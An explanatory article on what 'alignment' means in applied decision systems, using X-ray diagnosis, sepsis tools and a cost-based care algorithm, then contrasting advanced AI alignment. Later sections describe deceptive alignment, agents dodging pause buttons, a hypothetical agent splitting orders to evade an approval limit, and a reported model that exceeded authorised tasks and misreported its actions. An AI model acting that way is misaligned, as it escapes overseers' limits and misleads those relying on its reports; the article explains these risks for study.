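# Human-machine alignment in decision systems that people control

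## What does human-machine alignment mean in applied machine learning?

In applied machine learning, human-machine alignment is the fit between what a predictive or optimising system does and what the people responsible for a decision want from the system. The phrase appears in work on medical diagnosis, image recognition and self-driving vehicles, usually where a statistical model contributes to a decision that a person or organisation is responsible for. It has no agreed definition, and researchers and companies use it for at least five properties. A system can have one of these without another.

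### The parts of a decision system

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps between an image and a decision, using a tool that reads chest X-rays and a doctor who decides whether to treat the patient for pneumonia. The data are the pixels of the image and, during training, a label that records whether the patient had pneumonia. The model is a function that turns the pixels into a predicted probability of pneumonia, say 0.08. A rule then converts the probability into an action. The simplest rule is to recommend treatment only if the probability is above a threshold. Utility is a number that expresses how good the action is for the decision-maker, given whether the patient has pneumonia.

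The threshold follows from the utilities. Autor and colleagues suppose that a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. With a loss of 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a missed case and 0 for a correct decision, treating a patient whose probability of pneumonia is p has an expected loss of 1 − p, and withholding treatment has an expected loss of 99p. Treatment therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 0.01. The patient at 0.08 gets treatment, although she probably does not have pneumonia. A doctor who regarded the two errors as equally bad would set the threshold at 0.5 and, given the same prediction, send her home.

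A loss function is the formula that scores the model's errors during training. A common one is logarithmic loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the patient has pneumonia, a predicted probability of 0.9 for pneumonia gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss small.

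A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. The label "pneumonia" is a proxy, because the doctor ultimately wants to know whether treatment would help. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) take the benefit of treatment as the quantity to predict, but they note that a hospital can observe this benefit only in patients it has treated.

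Calibration means that predicted probabilities match frequencies, so events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The threshold of 0.01 makes sense only if a prediction of 0.01 corresponds to about one case in a hundred. But calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated score can still be wrong for subgroups. Suppose half the patients scored at 0.3 are young and half are old, and 10% of the young patients and 50% of the old ones have pneumonia. The score is calibrated because 30% of these patients have pneumonia, but it is too high for the young patients and too low for the old ones.

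A decision system includes a model, a decision rule and the people who use, approve or change the resulting action. The Cambridge thesis *Aligning Models for Human-Centric Decision Systems* starts from this whole system because models make mistakes and bear no responsibility for them. In medicine, a doctor with authority over the treatment is the decision-maker. Her wishes may differ from those of the patient or the engineer. Autor and colleagues point out that an engineer's idea of good advice could reflect the preferences of the doctors, the hospital that buys the system or the software company that employs the engineer. Any claim that a tool is aligned therefore needs to specify whose utility counts.

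### Four arrangements of control

The same model can sit inside very different systems, depending on what a person has to do before an action takes effect.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What people do | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Displays a probability or a recommendation | The doctor chooses a treatment and orders it | No treatment follows |
| A person approves each action | Prepares an order for antibiotics | The doctor signs, changes or rejects the order | The order waits |
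| A person monitors and can stop the machine | Sends the order | The doctor watches the orders and cancels those she disagrees with | Treatment goes ahead |
| The machine acts within limits set beforehand | Sends any order that satisfies the hospital's rules | The hospital writes and revises the rules | Treatment goes ahead, within the rules |

The last column matters most in practice. If a busy doctor does nothing, the machine cannot act under advice or approval, but it goes ahead under monitoring. Real systems also mix these arrangements. For example, a hospital might let the tool move suspicious films to the front of the queue on its own but leave every prescription to a doctor.

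The research literature has several words for shared decisions, and they do not correspond exactly to these four. In *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues explain that "mixed-initiative" stresses how agency is divided between person and machine, "cooperation" implies mutual benefit despite distinct goals, "collaboration" implies common goals, and "hybrid" suggests that the human and machine processes blend. They infer from publication counts that authors increasingly use "collaboration" and "hybrid" as synonyms. None of these words specifies whether the person or the machine has final control over the decision.

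Some systems act too quickly for a person to approve each decision. A self-driving truck, for example, chooses a new course many times per second, so its makers have to rely on preset limits, monitoring, and the quality of what the machine has learned.

### Five uses of the phrase

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what must fit with what. In applied work, the answers vary a good deal.

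Alignment in the sense closest to its ordinary meaning is a shared objective. Autor and colleagues call it "external alignment" when the loss function produces a model which, combined with a decision rule, maximises the human's expected utility. For the X-ray tool, this means that the whole chain from pixels to treatment yields the best average result by the doctor's own weighting of errors. The loss function does not have to resemble the doctor's utility. Autor and colleagues found cases where building the doctor's weighting into the loss function gave worse results by the doctor's own standard.

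In a narrower sense, alignment means that the human's confidence and the model's are compatible. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model human-aligned if, roughly, the outcome never becomes less likely when the doctor's confidence and the model's confidence both rise or stay the same. A doctor who treats when both are 0.7 can then sensibly treat when both are 0.8. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) still uses this sense, assuming alignment in its analysis of how a decision-maker could learn, case by case, how high the machine's confidence must be before acting. The property makes the model's numbers easier to use, but it does not show whether anyone has chosen a sensible threshold.

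Other researchers use "human-machine alignment" to mean agreement between a person's answer and the model's. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) measured it as the share of cases in which a participant chose the same label as the model, and interpreted a high share as a sign of trust.

In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. They start with an existing measure, error consistency, which is how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same item, corrected for chance. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or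 0.5.

Xu and colleagues object that this treats all shared errors alike. One system may mistake bears for cats and another may mistake them for books, and an observer would hardly say that the two err in the same way. Their own measure, misclassification agreement, looks only at items that both systems get wrong and asks how often they give the same wrong answer, again with a correction for chance. Pairs of people and pairs of models tended to score higher than pairs made up of a person and a model. (With only two possible answers, as in "pneumonia or not", two mistaken readers always make the same mistake, so the measure needs tasks with more classes.)

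Self-driving companies provide the clearest examples of the remaining two uses, imitation of human behaviour and learning from human feedback. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, combines them. Its software proposes many possible trajectories, ranks them, begins to follow the best one and repeats the process many times per second. The ranking comes mainly from recordings of expert human drivers, so an aligned truck in this sense drives as a good driver probably would. Training gives each trajectory in a given scene a reward, a number for how good it is, and adjusts these rewards to make the experts' actual driving as probable as possible. Under the maximum-entropy model that Bagnell cites, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so a trajectory with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times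 as likely.

Recordings don't cover some rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, so Aurora uses feedback for these. Annotators judge the software's behaviour in virtual tests, and the company can learn a reward from judgements that trajectory A is better than trajectory B. Language-model developers use the same family of methods, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jessica (2024) explains in *who understands alignment anyway*, a post on an academic statistics blog, that annotators, often without special experience, pick the output they prefer under loose criteria such as "most helpful", and a statistical model turns their choices into a utility function. Aurora also adds fixed constraints to what it learns, such as a rule that the truck must not leave the roadway. Bagnell's post explains the system's design but gives no measurements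 of how well its behaviour matches what the company wants.

The feedback approach assumes that people know what they want and can express it consistently. Daniel Langkilde, who heads Kognic, a supplier of data for automated driving, treats this as the central issue in the tbtech opinion piece *AI alignment*. For him, alignment is about agreeing on expectations, and his example is how hard it is to define a road once driveways, level crossings and dirt paths are considered. He has a commercial interest in companies buying more human feedback, but the difficulty is real, because if two annotators disagree about where the road ends, the vehicle will learn an average that neither of them holds.

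### Why the uses come apart

Alignment has no standard definition, and several reviews have criticized this. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes the terminology as inconsistent and imprecise. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found that authors often use words such as "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably without explaining the difference. The doctor's case illustrates such distinctions. Her instruction may be to flag every film above 1%, while her intention is to catch pneumonia without flooding the ward with false alarms. She may ignore most flags at the end of a night shift, and this behaviour reveals a preference of a kind, though hardly one she would want the tool to learn. The patient's interest is distinct from all of these. Shen and colleagues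 also argue that alignment runs in both directions, since people adapt to the machine too. For example, a doctor who learns when the tool tends to fail improves the fit without any change to the model.

Jha and colleagues also argue that, across the wider field, a measure that promotes alignment in one sense can work against it in another. The applied uses show this most plainly when alignment means agreement in one case and a shared objective in the other. Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 films correctly. A model that reproduces her readings agrees with her on all 100 but is right on only 80, while a model that is right on all 100 agrees with her on only 80. The first model is better aligned in the sense of agreement, but it repeats her 20 errors and so serves her aim of treating the right patients much less well. Furby and colleagues' results also suggest this conflict, since greater agreement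 came without a significant gain in accuracy.

Shared errors have the same drawback. Xu and colleagues say that models better aligned with people are more trustworthy. This is partly true, because a person can anticipate mistakes that resemble her own. But a second reader is useful largely because it catches what the first one missed. If a tool misreads exactly the same films as the doctor, it will make her more confident in her errors when she most needs a warning.

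*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment should be assessed against a target fixed in advance, because intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event. Suppose the tool gives a patient a 0.005 probability of pneumonia, the doctor withholds treatment, and the patient turns out to have pneumonia. This bad outcome is not evidence of misalignment on its own. The doctor's stated trade-off called for no treatment below 0.01, and if the model is calibrated, about one in every 200 patients with a score of 0.005 will have pneumonia.

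### Copying people or following stated rules

Imitation, agreement and human feedback all take something that people did or said as the standard. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that this builds statistical bias into a model. They describe alignment as changing a model's parameters θ based on the distance between the model and a target ω, written ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖, where f and g translate the two into comparable terms. Alignment is "empirical" if the target is observed human behaviour and "prescriptive" if it comes from axioms that people state beforehand. It is "forward" if it happens before deployment and "backward" if it happens during or after. They object to alignment that is both forward and empirical, and favour the other three combinations.

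| | Target: observed behaviour | Target: rules stated beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Train the X-ray tool to reproduce doctors' past decisions (Rodemann and colleagues oppose this) | Write down the requirements for a good decision and build the tool to meet them |
| During or after deployment | Let doctors inspect explanations of the tool's output, and correct the model where it goes against their intentions | Enforce written rules on the running system |

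Suppose a hospital trains its tool on past treatment decisions. The X-rays come only from patients whom a doctor chose to X-ray, so they do not represent the people the tool will be used on if the hospital screens more widely. Doctors also acted on things they noticed at the bedside and never recorded. The model may attribute the effect of these unrecorded observations to recorded variables such as age or sex, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. Once the tool is in use, doctors react to it, so their later decisions already reflect its influence. Rodemann and colleagues list many more such biases and stress that, apart from ordinary sampling error, a larger data set does not reduce them. They think forward alignment makes the problem worse because, after training, the bias is hard to separate from the rest of what the model has learned.

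Rodemann and colleagues argue for stated rules because people are better at agreeing on principles of rational choice than at acting on them. The standard example is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. Experimental subjects often violate this principle even though they accept it. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that works out what follows by transitivity after every answer and never asks about those pairs. If a doctor ranks patient A as more urgent than B, and B as more urgent than C, the program records A above C without asking. The resulting ranking is consistent but can still be wrong, and by skipping the question, the procedure misses any contradictory answer that might have exposed a mistake in an earlier one.

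An experiment in text generation illustrates the argument. It compares two methods of selecting each next word with GPT2-XL, an older language model. One method scored higher on resemblance to human-written text, while the other scored higher on a stated standard that combines coherence with variety. Human evaluators preferred the text from the second method, by 57% to 73% for coherence across three collections of texts and by about 61% for fluency. The example shows that resemblance to human output can be a poor guide to quality. It is weaker support for favoring stated rules over observation in general, because the evaluators' preferences are themselves empirical evidence of the kind being questioned.

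Axioms also cannot fully determine a person's priorities. Transitivity keeps a doctor's priorities consistent, but it does not set how much worse a missed pneumonia is than a false alarm, whether 99 times as bad or 20. Someone has to choose that number, and asking doctors or watching what they do is an obvious way to inform the choice.

Rodemann and colleagues concede that imitation has advantages where the main goal is good prediction, and they cite language models that, after training on human preferences, matched or beat larger models at lower cost. Bagnell makes a more fundamental argument, that much of good driving is too subtle to write down and that other road users need the truck to be predictable, which means it should behave roughly as a person would. Human-like behaviour is then part of what the company wants from the truck rather than just a proxy for it. This makes the statistical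 objection much weaker, although the choice of which drivers to copy can still introduce bias.

Rodemann and colleagues point to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned without records of human play and surpassed a predecessor trained on them. But Go has a written rule that determines who has won. Diagnosing pneumonia falls between Go and driving, because a later test or the patient's recovery can often show whether a reading was right. When such evidence exists, a hospital has little reason to only copy its doctors' past decisions. When it does not, the doctors' judgement may be the best standard available, and the hospital should record whose judgement it used and which patients it covered.

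## How does it differ from the alignment of advanced AI systems?

Researchers who study advanced AI use "alignment" for systems that form plans and carry them out, possibly with more skill than the people overseeing them. The X-ray tool does neither, because it only advises a doctor. Researchers in both fields want the machine to serve a human purpose, but they worry about different failures.

| | X-ray tool that advises a doctor | Advanced AI agent |
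|---|---|---|
| What people try to align | A predicted probability and a decision rule | A system that plans and acts |
| Where the objective sits | In the loss function and the threshold, which people can read and change | In the training objective, and possibly in a goal that the system acquired during training and nobody wrote down |
| Who acts last | The doctor | Often the agent |
| How failure shows itself | As errors that the hospital can count once it learns the true diagnoses | Possibly as good test results followed by harmful actions |
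| Whether the system might work against correction | No, because it has no goal that retraining would frustrate | Possibly, if correction would keep it from reaching its goal |

The right-hand column includes both what researchers have observed and what they fear. The two columns are ends of a range. For example, a tool that the doctor only monitors already acts last whenever she is busy.

### Intent, outer and inner alignment

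In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined intent alignment as an AI system trying to do what people want it to do. His stereotypical bad case is a system that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Because the definition concerns what the system aims at, an honest mistake does not violate it. An assistant that looks for the cheapest flight to Paris but misses it because an airline's website is down is still intent-aligned, although its mistake costs money. If it instead aims to earn commission for a booking site, it is misaligned even when it happens to pick the cheapest flight.

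An ordinary classifier, such as the X-ray tool, does not try to do anything, so applied researchers judge alignment by results. For external alignment as Autor and colleagues use the term, for example, it does not matter why a model falls short of the doctor's best expected utility.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) divides the problem differently, into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the fit between the loss function and the goal the programmers intended. Inner alignment is the fit between the loss function and the objective the trained model itself optimizes for, if it has one.

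Many models pursue no objective of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does not search, so the optimiser was the person who designed it. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers generally do not optimise anything themselves. When training does produce a model that runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call the model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

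One example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries to reach something red earns the same reward in these mazes as one that tries to reach a door, so the rewards don't distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the first agent may pass the door and go to a red object instead. If the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors, outer alignment holds and the failure is one of inner alignment.

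The X-ray tool has a direct counterpart to outer alignment, which is how well its loss function and the label "pneumonia" represent what the doctor wants. It has no counterpart to inner alignment in the strict sense, because it runs no search of its own. But a classifier's training data can contain the same ambiguity. If every pneumonia patient in the training set came from a ward whose scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the film, the tool may learn to look for the mark, and it would then give poor probabilities at another hospital. The maze agent's failure is more worrying because the agent keeps its skill in the new setting and so reaches the wrong thing efficiently.

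Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a model learns what its training rewards and scores well as a means to some other goal. Jha and colleagues explain that a system whose goal conflicts with people's wishes has an incentive to hide that goal until they can no longer interfere. Both an aligned model and a deceptive one can therefore produce good test results. This is why correcting advanced systems is a research problem in its own right, whereas a hospital that dislikes its X-ray tool can retrain or remove it.

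Hubinger and colleagues argue from definitions, thought experiments and a loose analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction although many choose not to have children. Their argument shows that inner misalignment is conceivable, but not how common it is. They say the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood, and they leave open the possibility that developers could avoid the problem by preventing such models from arising.

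### Wiener's warning about purposes

People worried about giving machines the wrong purpose before either field existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

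One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even though the factory has no goal of its own and resists nobody. The number of bottles is a bad proxy for what the owner wants, and he lacks the information he needs to know when to stop. Wiener compares this to ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they get no feedback about their body's position. Doctors are in a similar situation if their hospital lets them override the X-ray tool but never tells them which cases the tool missed.

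Wiener's other examples are closer to the worries about advanced AI. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control over them. A learning machine trained on war games might win on points by sacrificing the nation's survival. He also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both intelligent and obedient, and compared this to the position of a slaveholder whose clever slave ends up directing him.

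Wiener's warning that the purpose must be exactly right applies only to the extent that people cannot intervene. Designers of applied systems often rely on intervention, so they can accept an imperfect proxy for the purpose. Many researchers on advanced AI doubt that intervention will always be possible, so they put much more weight on getting the purpose right.

### Whether "alignment" names one problem

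A common origin does not settle whether one word should cover both problems. Jha and colleagues argue that the word now covers three ideals that compete with one another:

- Task reliability means that a system does what its developers or users want, so any output that falls short of the best possible one counts as misaligned.
- Social judiciousness means that systems in use do not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
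- Takeover avoidance means that very capable future systems do not optimise for undesirable effects in the world.

The X-ray tool mostly raises questions of task reliability, but also of social judiciousness if it serves some groups of patients worse than others. Jha and colleagues trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research on AI takeover around 2016 and find that other academics and companies adopted it later.

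The ideals can conflict because they respond to different dangers. Some harms come from incompetence, such as a language model presenting falsehoods as facts, and others from competence directed at the wrong goal. Making a model more accurate reduces the first kind of harm, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more capable. A model that better understands its situation could be better at evading oversight or deliberately underperforming in tests. Similarly, training a model to produce inoffensive written reasoning may leave its bad behaviour intact and teach it to conceal its intentions.

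One objection is that a single broad concept of alignment could include all three ideals. Jha and colleagues reply that no single ideal can unify them if a measure advances one and damages another. That doesn't follow, because a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, and doctors still have one concept of health. The conflict does show that a single alignment score would hide a trade-off that people should make openly.

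A more modest objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. They answer that outside evaluations may still test for the wrong thing, since an audit for demographic bias does not reveal whether a model can copy itself to other computers. This shows that the ideals need different tests, but not that they compete. How often they compete is an empirical question. Jha and colleagues propose measuring, for example, how often fewer false statements come with a greater capacity for scheming, but they report no such measurements.

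*HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024) argues that alignment is a type of human-centered computing, an established field that includes human-computer interaction. It suggests that researchers may not need the word "alignment". For more than 40 years, researchers in the field have asked who a technology's users are, how to find out what they want, how stable those wants are and whether users can help with the design. All of these questions apply to the X-ray tool.

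Jessica's blog post reports similar criticism that the concept is nebulous. She compares a researcher in human-computer interaction to a consulting statistician, whose clients want a better technique but are often helped most by hearing that their question calls for different data. In a reply to a reader, she gives the example of a display of outbreak data for global health experts. Its designers first assumed that they should show statistical uncertainty, then realised that the larger uncertainty came from differences in data quality between places. The experts accounted for these differences only in their heads, and a better chart of statistical uncertainty would not have changed that.

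Gilbert's argument is persuasive for the applied problem, but he explicitly sets aside the concerns about artificial general intelligence that gave rise to the term "alignment". A commenter on Jessica's post describes a case in which part of a powerful system acquires a goal incompatible with human goals, and the system is clever enough to manipulate people. The commenter finds it unclear how a better interface would help. Jessica answers that her field covers far more than the interface, though she does not expect it to solve many of the specific technical problems.

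*SPEAR* (2026) extends the case for interaction design to AI agents, arguing that people maintain and repair alignment after deployment through clarification, pausing and correction. In most applied systems, making a pause button work is ordinary engineering. But if an agent has a reason to avoid being paused, the button works only when the agent cannot get around it or does not try to. Better interaction design can help people know when to press the button, but it does not resolve the question of inner alignment.

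### Agents that make business decisions

Language-model agents share features of both problems because they can do ordinary tasks independently. Such an agent is a language model that can use software tools and decides at each step which one to use next. Suppose a company needs 20 laptops at a total cost of £18,000. A conventional decision system predicts which suppliers will deliver late, and a manager chooses a supplier and signs the order. An agent is told to buy the laptops by Friday, is given access to email, suppliers' websites and the payment system, and makes the purchase itself.

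The first assumption to fail is that the machine only advises. If the agent can pay a supplier, the manager may learn of the decision after the payment is made. She can no longer weigh the agent's output against other evidence, and her judgement affects the purchase only if the agent must wait for it.

The set of actions is no longer fixed either. Setting the doctor's threshold meant assigning a loss to only four combinations of action and diagnosis. An agent that chooses among 10 operations at each of six steps has a million possible sequences (10⁶), and nobody can assign a loss to each of them. Limits become harder to write for the same reason. If the company requires a manager's approval for any order above £10,000, the agent could place two orders of £9,000, which satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. The agent could do this without a hostile goal, since splitting the order may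 be the quickest way to finish by Friday.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, identifies this kind of independence, or autonomy, as one of the most prominent motivations for research on value alignment. It quotes an earlier argument that a broader range of actions makes alignment harder to ensure and its failures more damaging. Alignment also becomes harder to check. Jha and colleagues point out that evaluating whether a system performs a fixed task is often easier than evaluating whether it avoids all the ways it could go wrong. For example, the manager can count the laptops on Friday, but she can't learn from the count what else the agent did to get them.

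A commercial model recently showed these problems. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned an October release and had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human assistance. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also did not accurately disclose what it had done.

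The inaccurate disclosure also undermines the assumption that the person can see what the machine contributed. The X-ray tool's contribution is the number on the screen, but a manager who supervises an agent may have little information except the agent's own summary. If the summary leaves out the split order, her authority to cancel it is of little use. Like Wiener's factory owner, she could stop the machine but does not know that she should.

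The case is weaker evidence about the model's goals. It comes from a company's tests of its own product, and Rai's article gives no failure rates. The model may have behaved this way because it misunderstood the limits of its task, because its training rewarded finished work too heavily, or because it acquired a goal that its developers did not intend. Only the last is a failure of inner alignment. The people who had the final say were the developer's staff, working before the release. A company buying laptops could rarely run comparable tests.

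### Whether applied methods carry over

The case for treating applied work as practice is strongest for outer alignment. Every system needs a target, and an X-ray tool lets researchers study how to choose one in a setting where later tests can often reveal the right answer and a single mistake rarely disrupts the whole hospital. Researchers can also study how often people catch the tool's errors and whether relying on it weakens the skills needed to catch them. Gilbert makes a related argument, inviting alignment researchers to use the existing methods of human-centered computing instead of reinventing them under new names. The split laptop order also supports this view, since accountants knew that people could split orders to get around a spending limit long before AI agents existed.

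The case against is that a system can do well in tests while pursuing the wrong goal. Applied methods compare a system's outputs with outcomes in cases like those it will meet later. An agent that pursues red objects instead of doors would pass this test in any maze with red doors, so testing it in more of them would not reveal the error. Testers can add blue doors, but they may not think of every relevant change. A deceptive system would be even harder to detect, because it could behave differently whenever it recognised a test. Calibration does not help much, since a model can report accurate probabilities and use them to pursue the wrong goal.

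These arguments are compatible because they apply to different methods. Ways of finding out what people want should work fairly well for agents too. Thresholds work for agents only where someone can list the actions and their consequences. Good average results on past cases are weak evidence about a system that might pursue a different goal in new cases.

A company can also change the agent's job so that more of the applied methods work. The laptop buyer could let the agent draft orders but not send them, add up all orders to one supplier before applying the £10,000 limit, and keep the payment records where the agent cannot edit them. A person would then see a known type of action before it took effect, much as the doctor does with a prescription. The company would lose some of the speed and independence it wanted from an agent.

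## How does a system come to optimise the wrong thing?

The agent that split the laptop order kept to the written limit but defeated the limit's purpose. A predictive tool can also miss its purpose when people choose a label, train on data that earlier decisions have shaped, reduce several aims to one score, or act on the score and so change the records it depends on.

### A wrong target and a poor prediction

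Suppose a clinic has one free place in a programme of extra nursing help for very ill patients. Patient A has a need of 8 on a ten-point scale, and her care cost £5,000 last year. Patient B has a need of 6, and his care cost £7,000. The clinic wants to help the patient with the greater need, but its records contain spending rather than need, so it ranks patients by predicted spending. If each patient's care costs the same next year as last year, a perfect model would predict £5,000 for A and £7,000 for B, and B would get the place. More data or a larger model would not help, because the predictions are already correct. A less accurate model that predicted £5,000 for A but £4,000 for B would give A the place, but only by luck.

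Now suppose the clinic does measure need, and its model estimates A's need at 5 and B's at 6. B gets the place again, but this time better inputs could move A's estimate closer to 8 and reverse the decision.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool that hundreds of US hospitals deployed, is a real example of a system that predicts a sensible target poorly. Doctors want to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that an external evaluation across 38,455 hospitalisations found that the tool caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Hospitals had used the tool routinely before anyone independent tested its accuracy. An ordinary accuracy test was enough to expose this problem, but the same kind of test would show no fault in the clinic's spending model.

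### Spending as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this failure in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for "high-risk care management", which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

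The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score was close to unbiased as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which put Black patients, on average, in the position of patient A. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

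To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, in the same way but with different labels, and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

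| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A team that compared only accuracy would have had little reason to worry about that choice, because each model did reasonably well at finding patients who scored high on the other two labels.

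Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The analysis used stored data, so it does not show how many more patients received help or whether their health improved. Chronic conditions are also a proxy for health, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. A patient who rarely sees a doctor can therefore look healthier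 than she is.

Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the health system wanted. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, points out that the health system may have wanted only to spend less. In that case, the label matched the goal, and critics should object to the goal itself. But total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that only wanted to save money would have done better to predict avoidable costs.

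The choice of inputs can worsen the effect of a biased label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines this problem for the same kind of programme. Suppose a developer adds the patient's distance from the nearest hospital. If people who live far away use less care, the new input improves the prediction of spending but lowers the scores of remote patients who are just as ill as those nearby. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) gives a real example, a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These mark people who use a lot of health care and have no relevance to stroke itself.

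### How past treatment shapes the data

A sensible label can also mislead if the data come from patients whom doctors have already treated. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

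The data correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without hospital care, their risk of dying would have been much higher.

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 11% of all patients die under usual care. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients. A doctor deciding whether to send one home needs to know the 25% risk at home, which is hard to estimate because the records contain few asthmatic patients who were sent home. If she follows the model and sends the patient home, the patient loses the intensive care that kept the risk at 5%.

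The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which on one data set reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.) The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. It could have repaired the asthma error, but it had no way to look for similar errors, for example in pregnant women, who might also have received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had made the same error about asthma, but the team could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

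If the team deletes the asthma input, the model may still underestimate the risk to asthmatic patients, either by treating them as average or by recovering the pattern from inputs such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues mention another repair, which is to reflect the care asthmatic patients received by relabelling them all as deaths, but admit that this confuses care with death.

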